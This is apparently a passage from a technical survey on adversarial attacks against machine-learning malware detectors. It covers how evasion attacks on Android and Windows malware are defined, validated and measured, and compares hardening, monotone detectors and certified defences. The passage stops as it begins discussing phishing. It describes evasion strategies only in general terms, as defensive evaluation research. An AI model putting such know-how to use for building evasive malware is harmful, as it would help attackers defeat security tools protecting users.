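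If an altered program x' still behaves like the original x, it keeps the same label, so c(x') = c(x) and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. But c(x) itself may be wrong. If antivirus engines have wrongly flagged a disguised text editor, an altered copy that still edits text will be mislabeled too. Nor does a program become benign just because it fails the behavior check, since ransomware that can no longer encrypt anything may still steal passwords.

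*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls the underlying premise the oracle assumption, meaning that something can tell whether two files have the same functionality. The paper adapts this assumption from image research, where people can judge whether two pictures show the same thing. For malware, the comparison requires analysts or a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). An altered program can still count as malware without functioning identically, since ransomware with a broken progress bar is still ransomware.

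Li and colleagues build the oracle into the set of permitted changes, which includes only those that preserve the program's function. By this definition, every evasion is a real error, and broken programs, the counterpart of invalid images, are never counted. In practice, the evaluator has to approximate the oracle, so broken programs can be counted as evasions.

### Programs and their feature vectors

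In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formally define what an attack on real programs must achieve. The problem space Z contains real objects, such as apps, and the feature space X contains vectors, which are lists of numbers. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into its vector, x = φ(z), and the classifier works only from x.

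Drebin, a much-studied malware detector for Android apps, maps each app to a list of features in a simple way. As Li and colleagues describe it, each feature is 1 if the app contains a certain item and 0 if it doesn't. The items include permissions the app requests, system functions it calls and network addresses in its code. Drebin multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the app if the total is high enough.

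For a picture, the two spaces are almost the same. An attacker can calculate new colour values and save them as a new picture. Nobody can generally do this with a program, because the mapping has no inverse:

- Many programs can share one vector. Drebin records that an app may send text messages but not what the messages say. If a harmful app and a harmless one have the same vector, no classifier using those features can get both right.
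- Some vectors belong to no program. A file can't be 10 bytes long and contain the same byte value 200 times, but someone can easily write down a vector with those two numbers.

The mapping usually has no gradient either. Colour values can change gradually, but a program either requests a permission or doesn't. MalConv's learned byte vectors don't solve this, because a small change to one usually produces a vector that corresponds to no byte.

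### A vector that no working program has

Suppose a malicious app secretly sends text messages to expensive numbers. A detector uses four features: x1, the app asks for permission to send messages; x2, it contains the command that sends them; x3, it shows a live weather forecast; and x4, it connects to the internet. The detector has learned that weather apps are mostly harmless. It computes

score = x1 + x2 − x3 + x4

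and flags any app that scores 2 or more. The malicious app needs x1 and x2 to do its harm, and a live forecast needs a connection.

| Change | Vector | Score | Detector's answer | Does a working version exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | Malicious | Yes |
| Remove the permission | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | Harmless | No, the phone blocks the messages |
| Remove the command | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | Harmless | No, nothing sends the messages |
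| Add a forecast, no connection | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | Harmless | No, the forecast has no data |
| Add a forecast and a connection | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | Malicious | Yes |

Of the 16 possible vectors, 11 fool the detector, but none of them belongs to a working version of this malware. Besides the original, the only vector that belongs to a working version is (1, 1, 0, 1), which scores 3 and is still detected. An evaluator who attacked only the vectors would report that changing a single feature defeats the detector, even though no working version of the malware evades it.

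Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, states the general point. Write V(m) for all the versions of a malicious program m that preserve its function, and D for a detector that answers 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The successful attacks are

E(m, D) = {m' in V(m) : D(m') = 0},

and this set can be empty. (It is also empty for a detector that flags every file in the world, so an empty set is no proof of a good detector.)

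The internet connection in the last row is what Pierazzi and colleagues call a side-effect feature. The attacker wanted to change the vector by δ = (0, 0, 1, 0), but a working app also needed η = (0, 0, 0, 1). In general, the altered program has the vector

φ(z') = x + δ + η,

where η collects every feature that changed only because the program had to remain valid. Side effects can raise or lower the score. Here they cancelled the whole gain.

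Side effects can also outnumber the intended changes. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) repaired the software for Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Drebin and reran it. On average, the attack's planning step predicted 5.0 changed features per app, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate side effects exactly in advance. Scano and colleagues reply that, for Drebin at least, matching text strings is enough to list the features that each of their own, smaller changes affects.

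Attacks on vectors are still informative. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful feature-space attack is necessary for a real one, so if no vector within the limits fools the detector, no program within them does. It is also sufficient if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value without changing the others, as with the colour values of a picture. A defender can rely on the necessary condition only if the limits on the vectors are at least as wide as what real attackers can do. A cap on the number of changed features, such as the 20 allowed in one earlier study, doesn't ensure this.

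### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to specify four things:

- **Available transformations**: the kinds of change that the attacker can make. In their own Android experiments, the attacker could add code but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics**: what the altered object must still do or mean, and the tests that check it.
- **Plausibility**: what makes the object look genuine to a person who examines it.
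- **Robustness to preprocessing**: the automatic clean-up steps that the alteration has to survive, such as compressing a picture or deleting code that a program never uses. If A is such a step, the requirement is A(z') = z', meaning that the step leaves the altered object as it is.

An attack succeeds if the altered object meets all four constraints and the classifier gives it the label that the attacker wants.

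In one comparison of earlier studies, the norm bound on changes to an image serves as a proxy for both preserved meaning and plausibility. Programs have no such bound, so the evaluator has to check separately that an altered program still does what the original did.

### Why tests replace proof

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. If one could, it would also settle whether any given program ever does something harmful, which Cohen's argument rules out. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence through a finite set of tests, Υ. Programs z and z' are equivalent with respect to Υ if every test τ in the set gives the same result for both:

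⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦z'⟧^τ for all τ in Υ.

Equivalence with respect to Υ depends on which tests Υ contains. If the only test is whether a file opens, then working ransomware and a broken copy that opens and does nothing are equivalent. Adding tests can't increase the number of altered programs that pass, so it can lower an attack's success rate but not raise it. Two studies that both report "functionality preserved" may have used very different tests.

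Testing is also resource-intensive. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) concluded that most attacks still failed to preserve function and that running every altered sample in a sandbox was unrealistic.

### What each check can miss

Some researchers avoid running the altered program by arguing that their kind of change can't affect what it does. If a change only adds material that never runs, for example, the program should behave as before. When this guarantee by construction holds, it covers every situation the program could meet, which no set of tests can do. But it applies only to the design of the change, and the software that makes the change may have bugs. Some programs also break when they are taken apart and put back together. Scano and colleagues found two apps that stopped working properly after being unpacked and rebuilt without any alteration.

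Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, took a middle course by testing each kind of change beforehand on harmless programs and comparing their behaviour before and after it. They chose harmless programs because malware may behave differently when it detects that it is being watched. The test catches badly designed changes, but because they didn't run the finished samples, it misses faults that appear only when several changes combine or only in an oddly built piece of malware.

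The simplest direct check is a smoke test, which involves installing the altered program and perhaps starting it. A failure is strong evidence that something broke, but a pass is little evidence that the harmful part still works, because that part often runs in the background and may not start until much later.

A sandbox run records more, such as the files a program opens and the addresses it contacts, and the evaluator can compare these records for the original and altered versions. But *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) cites measurements in which 40–80% of malware used at least one technique to avoid analysis or to stop early in a sandbox. If both versions detect the sandbox and stop, their records match, but the match doesn't show whether the altered version can still do harm.

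Scano and colleagues used a real phone partly for this reason. They ran each original and its altered version for four minutes, while a program worked through the app's screens in the same order both times. An altered app passed if it didn't crash, ran none of the added function calls, and called every monitored system function that the original had called. None of the ten earlier Android attacks they reviewed had been checked by comparing execution traces (records of the calls made during a run) in this way.

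Even this check can be wrong in both directions. It is based on which functions ran, so an app that sent stolen data to the wrong address would apparently pass. Four minutes may also be too short to observe malware that delays its activity. An app can fail the check and still be dangerous if the call it lost had nothing to do with its harm.

The most direct evidence for the label comes from confirming the harmful act, as Zhu and colleagues did for their disguised ransomware. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020) describes a tool called Repackman, whose makers used screenshots to confirm that code added to ordinary apps had run. Such checks suit harm that is quick and visible. The harm is much harder to confirm in spyware that waits for its victim to open a banking app. Someone also has to work out what to look for in each kind of malware.

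*When the Guard failed the Droid* tests functionality by checking whether an altered app installs and starts without crashing. A separate "maliciousness" test is meant to establish that the harmful content survived. But an app passes this test if no more VirusTotal engines flag it than flagged the original, so an app with all its harmful content removed would easily pass.

### How many altered programs still worked

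Reported rates of altered malware that still works range from 0% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from which files each paper counts. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) reports that all 6,037 of its malware samples still worked after alteration, judging by VirusTotal's reports of their behaviour. Those samples are less than a tenth of the original dataset. The other files, though labelled malicious, were excluded because they did nothing recognisable when run even before alteration, either because they were broken or because they hid their behaviour. Excluding them is reasonable, since they showed no function that could be preserved.

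*When the Guard failed the Droid* tested whether its malicious apps worked before altering them, a baseline that many studies lack. Only 90% of the unaltered apps passed. After some alterations more than 80% still passed, a drop of less than 10 percentage points from that baseline, but after others few did.

*Tarallo* (2025) tested altered Windows malware by running each original and each altered version five times in a sandbox. Behaviour stayed the same in 89% of cases, whereas an earlier study of a similar attack reported 100%. Repeated runs help because a program's behaviour can vary between runs, so a single pair could differ by chance.

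Pierazzi and colleagues report that their attack evaded Drebin 100% of the time, but that figure covers only the apps their software managed to build. It built between 73.3% and 89.5% of the apps they tried to alter, depending on the detector and on how confident they wanted the detector's wrong answer to be. They attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, not to any limit on the attack. That is a fair reply to doubts about whether such attacks are possible, but a measure of how often this attack works should count the failures, which makes its success rate at most 89.5%. They checked the finished apps by installing and starting them on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

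Scano and colleagues put their own attack, also called DroidBreaker, and three earlier ones through successively stricter tests:

| Attack | Passed the smoke test | Ran without crashing | Kept the original's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi's attack, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi's attack, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
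| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The ADE row is the strongest evidence against smoke tests. ADE's developers had published these apps ready-made, and all of them passed the smoke test, but when Scano and colleagues ran 50 of them, 30 crashed.

The rows for Pierazzi's attack need more cautious reading. When Scano and colleagues ran the released software against Drebin, it built only 4 of 100 apps, and all four failed when started. After one repair it built all 100, but none of the 50 tested would run. A second repair fixed that. These failures don't prove that the apps from the original experiments were broken, because research software often stops working as the tools it depends on change. Even the repaired version's score is uncertain, since the results table gives 32 matching traces and the accompanying text gives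 38.

DroidBreaker's developers designed the test behind its score and excluded packed apps, whose code is compressed or encrypted. They attribute two of its four failures to rebuilding, which broke those apps even without changes, and the other two to monitoring software that couldn't record a complete trace. So a strict test can also reject apps that work.

Success rates are lower when only working apps are counted. With 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin on 84% of the apps in one dataset, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% both evaded it and still worked. For DroidBreaker, the corresponding figures are 94% and 86%. Scano and colleagues estimated the lower figures by multiplying the evasion rate by the average share of apps that kept their trace. This assumes that whether an app evades the detector is unrelated to whether it still works, which may be false if the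 apps that need the most changes are also the most likely to break.

The sample is also small. With 28 passes out of 50, AdvDroidZero's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 69%. The trace test is stricter than the label requires. If every app that ran without crashing counted as malware, the estimate would be about 71% instead of 48%. The right figure for the label probably lies between the two, and finding it would require checking whether the apps still carry out the harmful act.

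Some studies deliberately skip the check. Rullo used 11 attack techniques to generate 4,336 altered samples that a version of MalConv classified as harmless, and didn't run any of them. Rullo argues that samples used to train a detector don't need validation, but acknowledges that validating them could leave fewer samples. Skipping it still risks wrong labels, because a detector trained on broken files marked "malicious" may learn to flag harmless ones.

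### Must an attack survive clean-up and fool an analyst?

Scano and colleagues accept that changes must be feasible and that function must survive. They reject the other two constraints as strict requirements.

Pierazzi and colleagues want attacks to survive preprocessing because some alterations exploit features that a defender could easily remove. For example, an attack on PDF detectors revealed that the presence of font objects had a large and mistaken influence on the verdict. Defenders usually change such features first when they improve a detector, so an attack that doesn't need them is stronger.

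Scano and colleagues answer that the clean-up is difficult, because it is hard to work out which code in an app never runs, and removing the wrong code breaks the app. They add that no machine-learning malware detector includes such a step, and call the requirement "poorly specified and rarely supported". Their claim that no detector includes one may be too broad for research prototypes, since Li and colleagues list input transformation, which tries to undo an attacker's changes before classification, among eight kinds of defence.

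Their definition of that defence suggests a way to settle the matter. If a product cleans each file with a step A before its detector D sees it, the system under attack is D(A(z)), and an altered file z' succeeds if D(A(z')) comes out as "harmless". If A leaves z' unchanged, an attack that fools D also fools the whole system. The attack can still succeed if A changes the file slightly, because D might still get it wrong. An evaluator can therefore test the detector together with whatever clean-up the product actually performs. If it performs none, an attack that clean-up would have stopped still succeeds against that product, though the weakness may be easy to fix.

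The disagreement over plausibility is about whom the attacker has to fool. Pierazzi and colleagues think an altered app should look ordinary to an analyst who inspects it. Scano and colleagues regard evading a detector and fooling an analyst as separate goals, and cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found no compelling case in which attackers needed invisible changes. They also object that nobody has tested the claim of plausibility on people. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that their apps are plausible by construction because nearly all of the added code comes from real apps. They also show that most of the altered apps have ordinary statistics, such as size, but that doesn't show what an analyst would think. Testing plausibility on people is possible, since a study they cite on disguised authorship in source code surveyed developers.

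Scano and colleagues have the stronger argument about the reference label. An app that empties bank accounts is still malware when it has been clumsily altered and looks suspicious, so a detector that passes it has made an error. Plausibility does affect the chance that the attack gets past a whole organisation, including any analysts who examine doubtful files.

The formal framework can accommodate both positions, because an evaluator may leave the list of clean-up steps or the list of plausibility tests empty.

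## Robustness scores and guarantees for malware detectors

An attacker who alters malware needs the detector to label it harmless. Few attackers gain anything from making a detector flag a harmless file, so researchers usually attack only malicious files. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) likewise alters only malicious examples in its adversarial training. False alarms still matter, because a detector that flags every file can never be evaded but is useless. A robustness score for malware must therefore include both the share of malicious files that the detector flags and the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake.

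### Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious files | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 harmless files | 999 | 998,001 |

Slightly more than half of the alarms are false, even though the detector flags only one harmless file in a thousand. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the detector classifies 99.895% of the files correctly, slightly less than the 99.9% that a program would get right by never flagging anything.

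The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common malware is, although the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not. On a test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, the same detector would raise 950 true alarms and about one false alarm. Its F1 score would be 0.97, compared with 0.64 on the company's files. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples in LAMDA so that detectors would train on a wide range of malware. TESSERACT, an earlier study of bias in malware tests, used nine harmless apps for every malicious one. F1 scores from these two kinds of test set are not comparable.

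Most detectors give each file a score and flag the file if its score reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more malware. To compare two detectors fairly, an evaluator sets each threshold so that both have the same false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and then compares their detection rates.

Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which averages the detection rate over all possible false-positive rates and so can hide a serious loss at low ones. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened a detector of malicious PDF files. Its AUC stayed above 99%, but its detection rate dropped significantly at false-positive rates below 1%. That is the range that matters, because even a rate of 1% would give the company in the example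 9,990 false alarms.

### What an attack's success rate is a share of

Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 malicious files, and an attacker alters each of those 800. The detector now labels 600 of them harmless, but only 450 of the 600 still work. It still flags the other 200, of which 190 work. An evaluator could report any of these figures:

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
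|---|---|---|
| Evasions, out of malware detected beforehand | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Working evasions, out of malware detected beforehand | 450 / 800 | 56% |
| Working evasions, out of altered files that work | 450 / 640 | 70% |
| Working evasions, out of all malware | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| All working malware that gets through, altered or not | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates the attack success rate as a share of the malware detected before the attack. This isolates the effect of the attack, since malware that the detector already misses needs no alteration. But the rate is little guide to how much malware the detector misses overall. If a detector catches 10 of 1,000 malicious files and still catches those 10 after the attack, the attack success rate is 0%, although the detector misses 99% of the malware.

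This denominator also differs from one detector to the next. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested on malware that the model had detected, which was 1,069 files for their unhardened model. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by using only malware that all seven of their classifiers caught, but such a test set leaves out the malware that is hardest to recognise.

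Labels also affect the attack success rate. McFadden and colleagues normally counted an Android app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When they raised the threshold to four, the average success rate of their attack, which uses only the detector's verdicts, rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They point out that the stricter labels enlarged the set of malware that every classifier caught and gave the attacker better substitute classifiers to practise on.

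### Training on altered vectors or altered programs

Adversarial training needs many altered examples, and altered programs that still work are slow to produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured an average of 45 seconds for each altered Windows program, including a test run to check that it still worked. Altering a feature vector with PGD took 0.002 seconds. Developers would save a great deal of computation if training on vectors also protected a detector against real files.

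Tong and colleagues tested this on four PDF detectors. Their main attack, EvadeML, could insert, delete and swap parts of a PDF, and a sandbox checked that the result still behaved maliciously. They hardened each detector in rounds: attack it, add the successful evasions to the training data, retrain it and attack again. One version of each detector trained on altered PDFs and another on altered vectors. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious PDFs that they had kept out of training. The table gives the share of the 100 for which the attack failed:

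| Detector | Not hardened | Trained on altered PDFs | Trained on altered vectors | Vectors, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

SL2013 and Hidost examine how the parts of a PDF refer to one another, while PDFRate examines its content and metadata. Training on vectors was clearly worse for SL2013 and Hidost but not for PDFRate, so the choice of features matters. Reducing PDFRate's features to yes-or-no values was enough to stop this attack completely.

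The last column uses conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. The permission and the command in the text-message app are examples. SL2013 has only 8 conserved features among 6,087, but forbidding changes to those 8 during training raised its score from 62% to 87%.

Training on real files also had a weakness. Detectors hardened against EvadeML mostly scored 0% against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, whereas detectors trained on vectors with fixed conserved features scored 100%. Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN on vectors without building the PDFs, but they argue that adding the corresponding parts would be easy. A detector can apparently learn to resist the changes that one attack program makes without learning to resist the wider set of changes open to an attacker.

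Dyrmishi and colleagues got a less favourable result for vectors. They trained a Windows malware detector on 1,500 altered examples from one of several attacks, then tested it against AIMED, which alters real programs. Without this training, the detector caught 76.25% of the altered malware. Training on PGD's vectors raised this to only 76.83%, and using four times as many examples made no difference. Another attack, MoEvA2, follows known rules about Windows files, such as that the total number of imported functions can't be smaller than the number listed individually. Training on its vectors gave 75.75%. Training on AIMED's programs gave 95.24% and slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

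The size of the changes may explain part of the conflict with Tong and colleagues' results. By Dyrmishi and colleagues' measure, AIMED moved a file's vector about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while PGD moved it only 0.02 times that distance. Tong and colleagues' vector attack had no fixed bound and only a light penalty for large changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues' detector, a random forest of many decision trees, has no gradient, so they had to calculate PGD's changes on a neural network, and those changes may have suited the detector poorly. Because they used AIMED for both training and testing, the 95.24% doesn't show how the detector would perform against a different attack.

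Erdemir and colleagues also altered feature vectors, which is faster than altering real files, but they shaped the permitted changes to suit the data. Standard PGD limits a change δ by ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which treats all features alike. They used ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω lets some features change more than others or makes related features change together. For Windows malware, the most informed version of Ω allowed changes only to the three groups of features that the test attacks affected. At the same average size of change, every version they tried defended better against altered real files than the standard bound.

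### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Many defences for Android malware detectors have looked strong because the attacks that tested them were weak, as also happened with image classifiers. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attribute much of this weakness to rounding. An Android feature is 0 or 1, but a gradient attack typically produces values in between, such as 0.3, and rounding them can undo the attack. Against a defence called PAD-SMA, one well-known attack succeeded 8.25% of the time with an older rounding method and 36.82% with theirs.

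They then designed an attack for yes-or-no features and ran it on eight detectors. In earlier tests, 15 gradient attacks had succeeded against PAD-SMA less than 16.55% of the time. The new attack succeeded for 36.34% of the malware with fewer than 10 changed features, and for 94.56% with no limit on changes. Several other defences add a second model to detect tampering, and the attack evaded these more than 90% of the time with fewer than 10 changes.

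Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked only feature vectors and relied on an approximate method for turning them back into apps. A working app may not exist for every vector that evades detection, so their figures don't measure how often real malware could get past these defences. Their results do show that the earlier evidence for PAD-SMA's robustness was unsound.

McFadden and colleagues limited attackers to adding pieces of code from harmless apps. Their attack program, REPLICANT, learns by trial and error which pieces to add, and they used it to harden seven kinds of Android classifier over 15 rounds. A newly trained REPLICANT with full knowledge of the hardened classifiers succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and Pierazzi and colleagues' attack succeeded 16.3% of the time. When they used Pierazzi's attack for the hardening instead, REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time and Pierazzi's attack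 35.6%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of altered samples that REPLICANT produces while it is still learning.

Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the classifiers' average F1 score for the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. The protection also depended on knowing what attackers could add. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the classifiers using half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT's success rate was 8.7% with the same half and 91.3% with all of them. Similarly, an image classifier can withstand small colour changes but fail when someone warps the picture.

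Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) report even lower rates for Windows malware in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. They retrained detectors against an attack that adapted after each round. Evasion rates had reached 90% against standard or once-retrained detectors, but with repeated retraining they fell to between 0% and 1.89% for three malware families. The same attack program supplied both the training examples and the test, so Tong and colleagues' experience with MalGAN is a reason for caution about these low rates.

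### Detectors that additions can't fool

Hardening gives no guarantee against untried attacks, but a monotone detector gives one for a broad class of changes, because its score can never fall when an attacker only adds features.

Take a detector with two features. Let x₁ be 1 if an app contains a certain command for sending text messages, and x₂ be 1 if the app reads the phone's contacts. Otherwise each is 0. The detector computes

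s = a·x₁ + b·x₂,

where neither a nor b is negative, and flags the app if s is at least t. Write x₁', x₂' and s' for the values after an attacker has added material to the app.

1. Adding material can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0. So x₁' ≥ x₁ and x₂' ≥ x₂.
2. The score changes by s' − s = a(x₁' − x₁) + b(x₂' − x₂). No factor on the right is negative, so s' ≥ s.
3. If s was at least t, then s' is at least t too, and the detector still flags the app.

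The weather-app detector described earlier lacks this property because it subtracts a point for a live forecast.

Step 1 of the proof fails if the attacker can remove the command. Let a = 2, b = 1 and t = 2. An app that contains the command scores at least 2, so the detector flags it. If the attacker replaces the command with an equivalent one that isn't on the detector's list, x₁ becomes 0, the score drops to at most 1 and the detector no longer flags the app. If no equivalent exists, the attacker gains nothing by removing the command.

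Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, suggest handling known substitutions with one feature that counts either command. They also point out that features must not decrease when someone adds material to a file. Proportions can decrease. If 20 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values cuts that value's share from 20% to 10%. EMBER's features include proportions of this kind.

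Gimenez and colleagues also argue that every robust detector is in effect monotone. For the verdict, this follows from the definition of robustness. If 1 means "malicious" and 0 means "harmless", a detector is robust when no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, so permitted changes can never lower the verdict. The underlying score may still fall, as long as it stays above the threshold.

The drawback of monotonicity is that the detector can't use evidence that an app is harmless. Suppose a harmless app has every feature of a piece of malware, plus some others. A monotone detector has to score the harmless app at least as high as the malware, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that 32% of their malware had a harmless counterpart like this when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% did when detectors could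 use every feature.

Their own detector, MalSets, therefore has no fixed list. A general text model turns the name of each feature into a vector, and a small network converts that into 200 numbers, or channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps the highest value that any feature in the app produces. An added feature can raise that maximum but not lower it, and the final score is a sum of the channels with weights that are never negative. The table compares F1 scores, from 0 to 100, with no attacker present:

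| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

A full-knowledge attacker who could only add code evaded the ordinary versions with at least 96% of the malware they had detected, but never evaded the monotone versions. The proof guarantees the latter result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The monotone version of MalSets scores almost 10 points lower than its ordinary version, but still slightly higher than the ordinary versions of the other three detectors.

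### Certificates for a limited number of byte edits

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) offers a different guarantee, which covers removals as well as additions but only a limited number of them. It measures change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into another. Unlike a norm, edit distance works for files of different lengths.

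Their method adapts randomised smoothing by deleting bytes instead of adding noise. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with probability p, and runs a detector on what remains. The file counts as malicious if the share of copies flagged as malicious reaches a threshold ν.

Substitutions show most simply why this gives a guarantee. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes, and the same random deletions apply to the original file and the altered one. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r of those positions, and the two shortened copies are then identical. The share of copies flagged as malicious, μ, can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. The verdict stays the same as long as

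μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ν, or r ≤ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of the three kinds of edit. If the detector deletes 99.5% of bytes, flags 98% of the copies and uses a simple majority (ν = 0.5), the certificate covers 130 edits. Lowering ν to 0.2 extends it to 302 edits but makes false alarms more likely. That may be worthwhile, since attackers gain only from missed malware. As with images, the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level.

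The method gave MalConv a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 byte edits. It ran the detector on the order of a thousand times per file, whereas checking every possible edit would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. Huang and colleagues call the loss of ordinary accuracy minor, but the detector has to train on shortened files and each scan takes far more computation.

The main weakness of this guarantee is that it covers only small changes. In a file of two million bytes, 128 bytes are about one in 15,600, and an attacker can often add thousands of bytes that never run. Huang and colleagues can also count edits to whole machine instructions instead of bytes, which covers larger changes. Like Gilmer and colleagues, Gimenez and colleagues object to any limit on the size of changes to malware. A monotone detector's guarantee covers additions of any size but no removals, so neither guarantee includes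 the other.

As with images, a certificate can guarantee an invariance error. If a few edits within the certificate's limit turn a harmless program into a malicious one, the detector's verdict is guaranteed to stay "harmless". A monotone detector avoids this problem because its verdict can still change from "harmless" to "malicious".

### Testing in time order

Certificates and attack tests both start from a file that the detector already recognises. Detectors also miss malware that nobody altered to fool them, because new families appear, Android gains new functions and harmless apps change. In Herzog and colleagues' dataset, 85% of the distinct features found in the test years did not occur in the training year.

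A random split between training and test files hides this. If a malware family first appears in June, a random split can put some of its files in the training set and then test the detector on files from January. The detector would then have learned from files that didn't exist in January. Following TESSERACT, McFadden and colleagues train only on files older than the test files, keep malware to a realistic share of about 10%, and report how performance changes over time. The features also have to be chosen using only the older files, since a list drawn from the whole dataset would include features that appear only in later files.

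Haque and colleagues trained detectors on LAMDA's apps from 2013 and 2014, leaving out the last month of each year for testing, and then tested them on later years as well. One of the best detectors, which used boosted decision trees, gave these averages:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
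| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Results varied widely between years. F1 may have fallen partly because malware made up a smaller share of the data in some later years, but that can't explain why the detector missed a much larger fraction of it. A random split over all the years would have hidden most of this decline.

None of these misses is evidence of an evasion attack, which starts from a particular file that the detector catches. When a detector trained in 2014 misses malware in 2020, there is no such original file, and the malware's author may never have encountered the detector. These misses are still related to evasion, because avoiding detection is one reason malware changes.

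McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that the classifiers still detected, so malware the classifiers already missed did not count as a successful attack. Even so, the attack, REPLICANT, became easier as the classifiers aged. It succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the classifiers' training year, 78.7% from the following year and 95.4% from three years later.

Regular updates help with new malware but not necessarily with attacks. McFadden and colleagues followed classifiers for three years, in some cases adding 400 newly labelled apps to the training data each month. The F1 scores are averages over the whole period, and the attacker had full knowledge of the original classifiers:

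| Treatment | F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening once, then updates and further hardening each month | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates almost doubled the classifiers' F1 score but left them nearly as easy to evade as before. The updates also removed some of the protection from earlier hardening, unless each update included newly altered malware.

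The lowest attack rates in the table probably overstate the classifiers' robustness, because the attack program was trained only at the start and never adapted to the hardened classifiers. When McFadden and colleagues trained a new attack program against classifiers hardened once, it succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the original program.

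## Attacks that must deceive a classifier and still work on people

A phishing page works only if someone believes it and types in a password, whereas ransomware encrypts files whether or not its victim finds it convincing. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, therefore treat phishing detection as two steps. A program blocks or displays the page, and a person who sees it then decides whether to trust it.

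Several other attacks also have to get past a classifier and then work on people:

| Case | Who or what settles the label | The attack fails, even if it fools the classifier, when |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing page | Analysts who find out who runs the page and what it collects | Nobody believes the page, or it doesn't store the password |
| Image spam | Recipients, who know what mail they want | Nobody can read the advertisement |
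| Pirated video | The rights holder's records of who may show it | Viewers can't follow the match |
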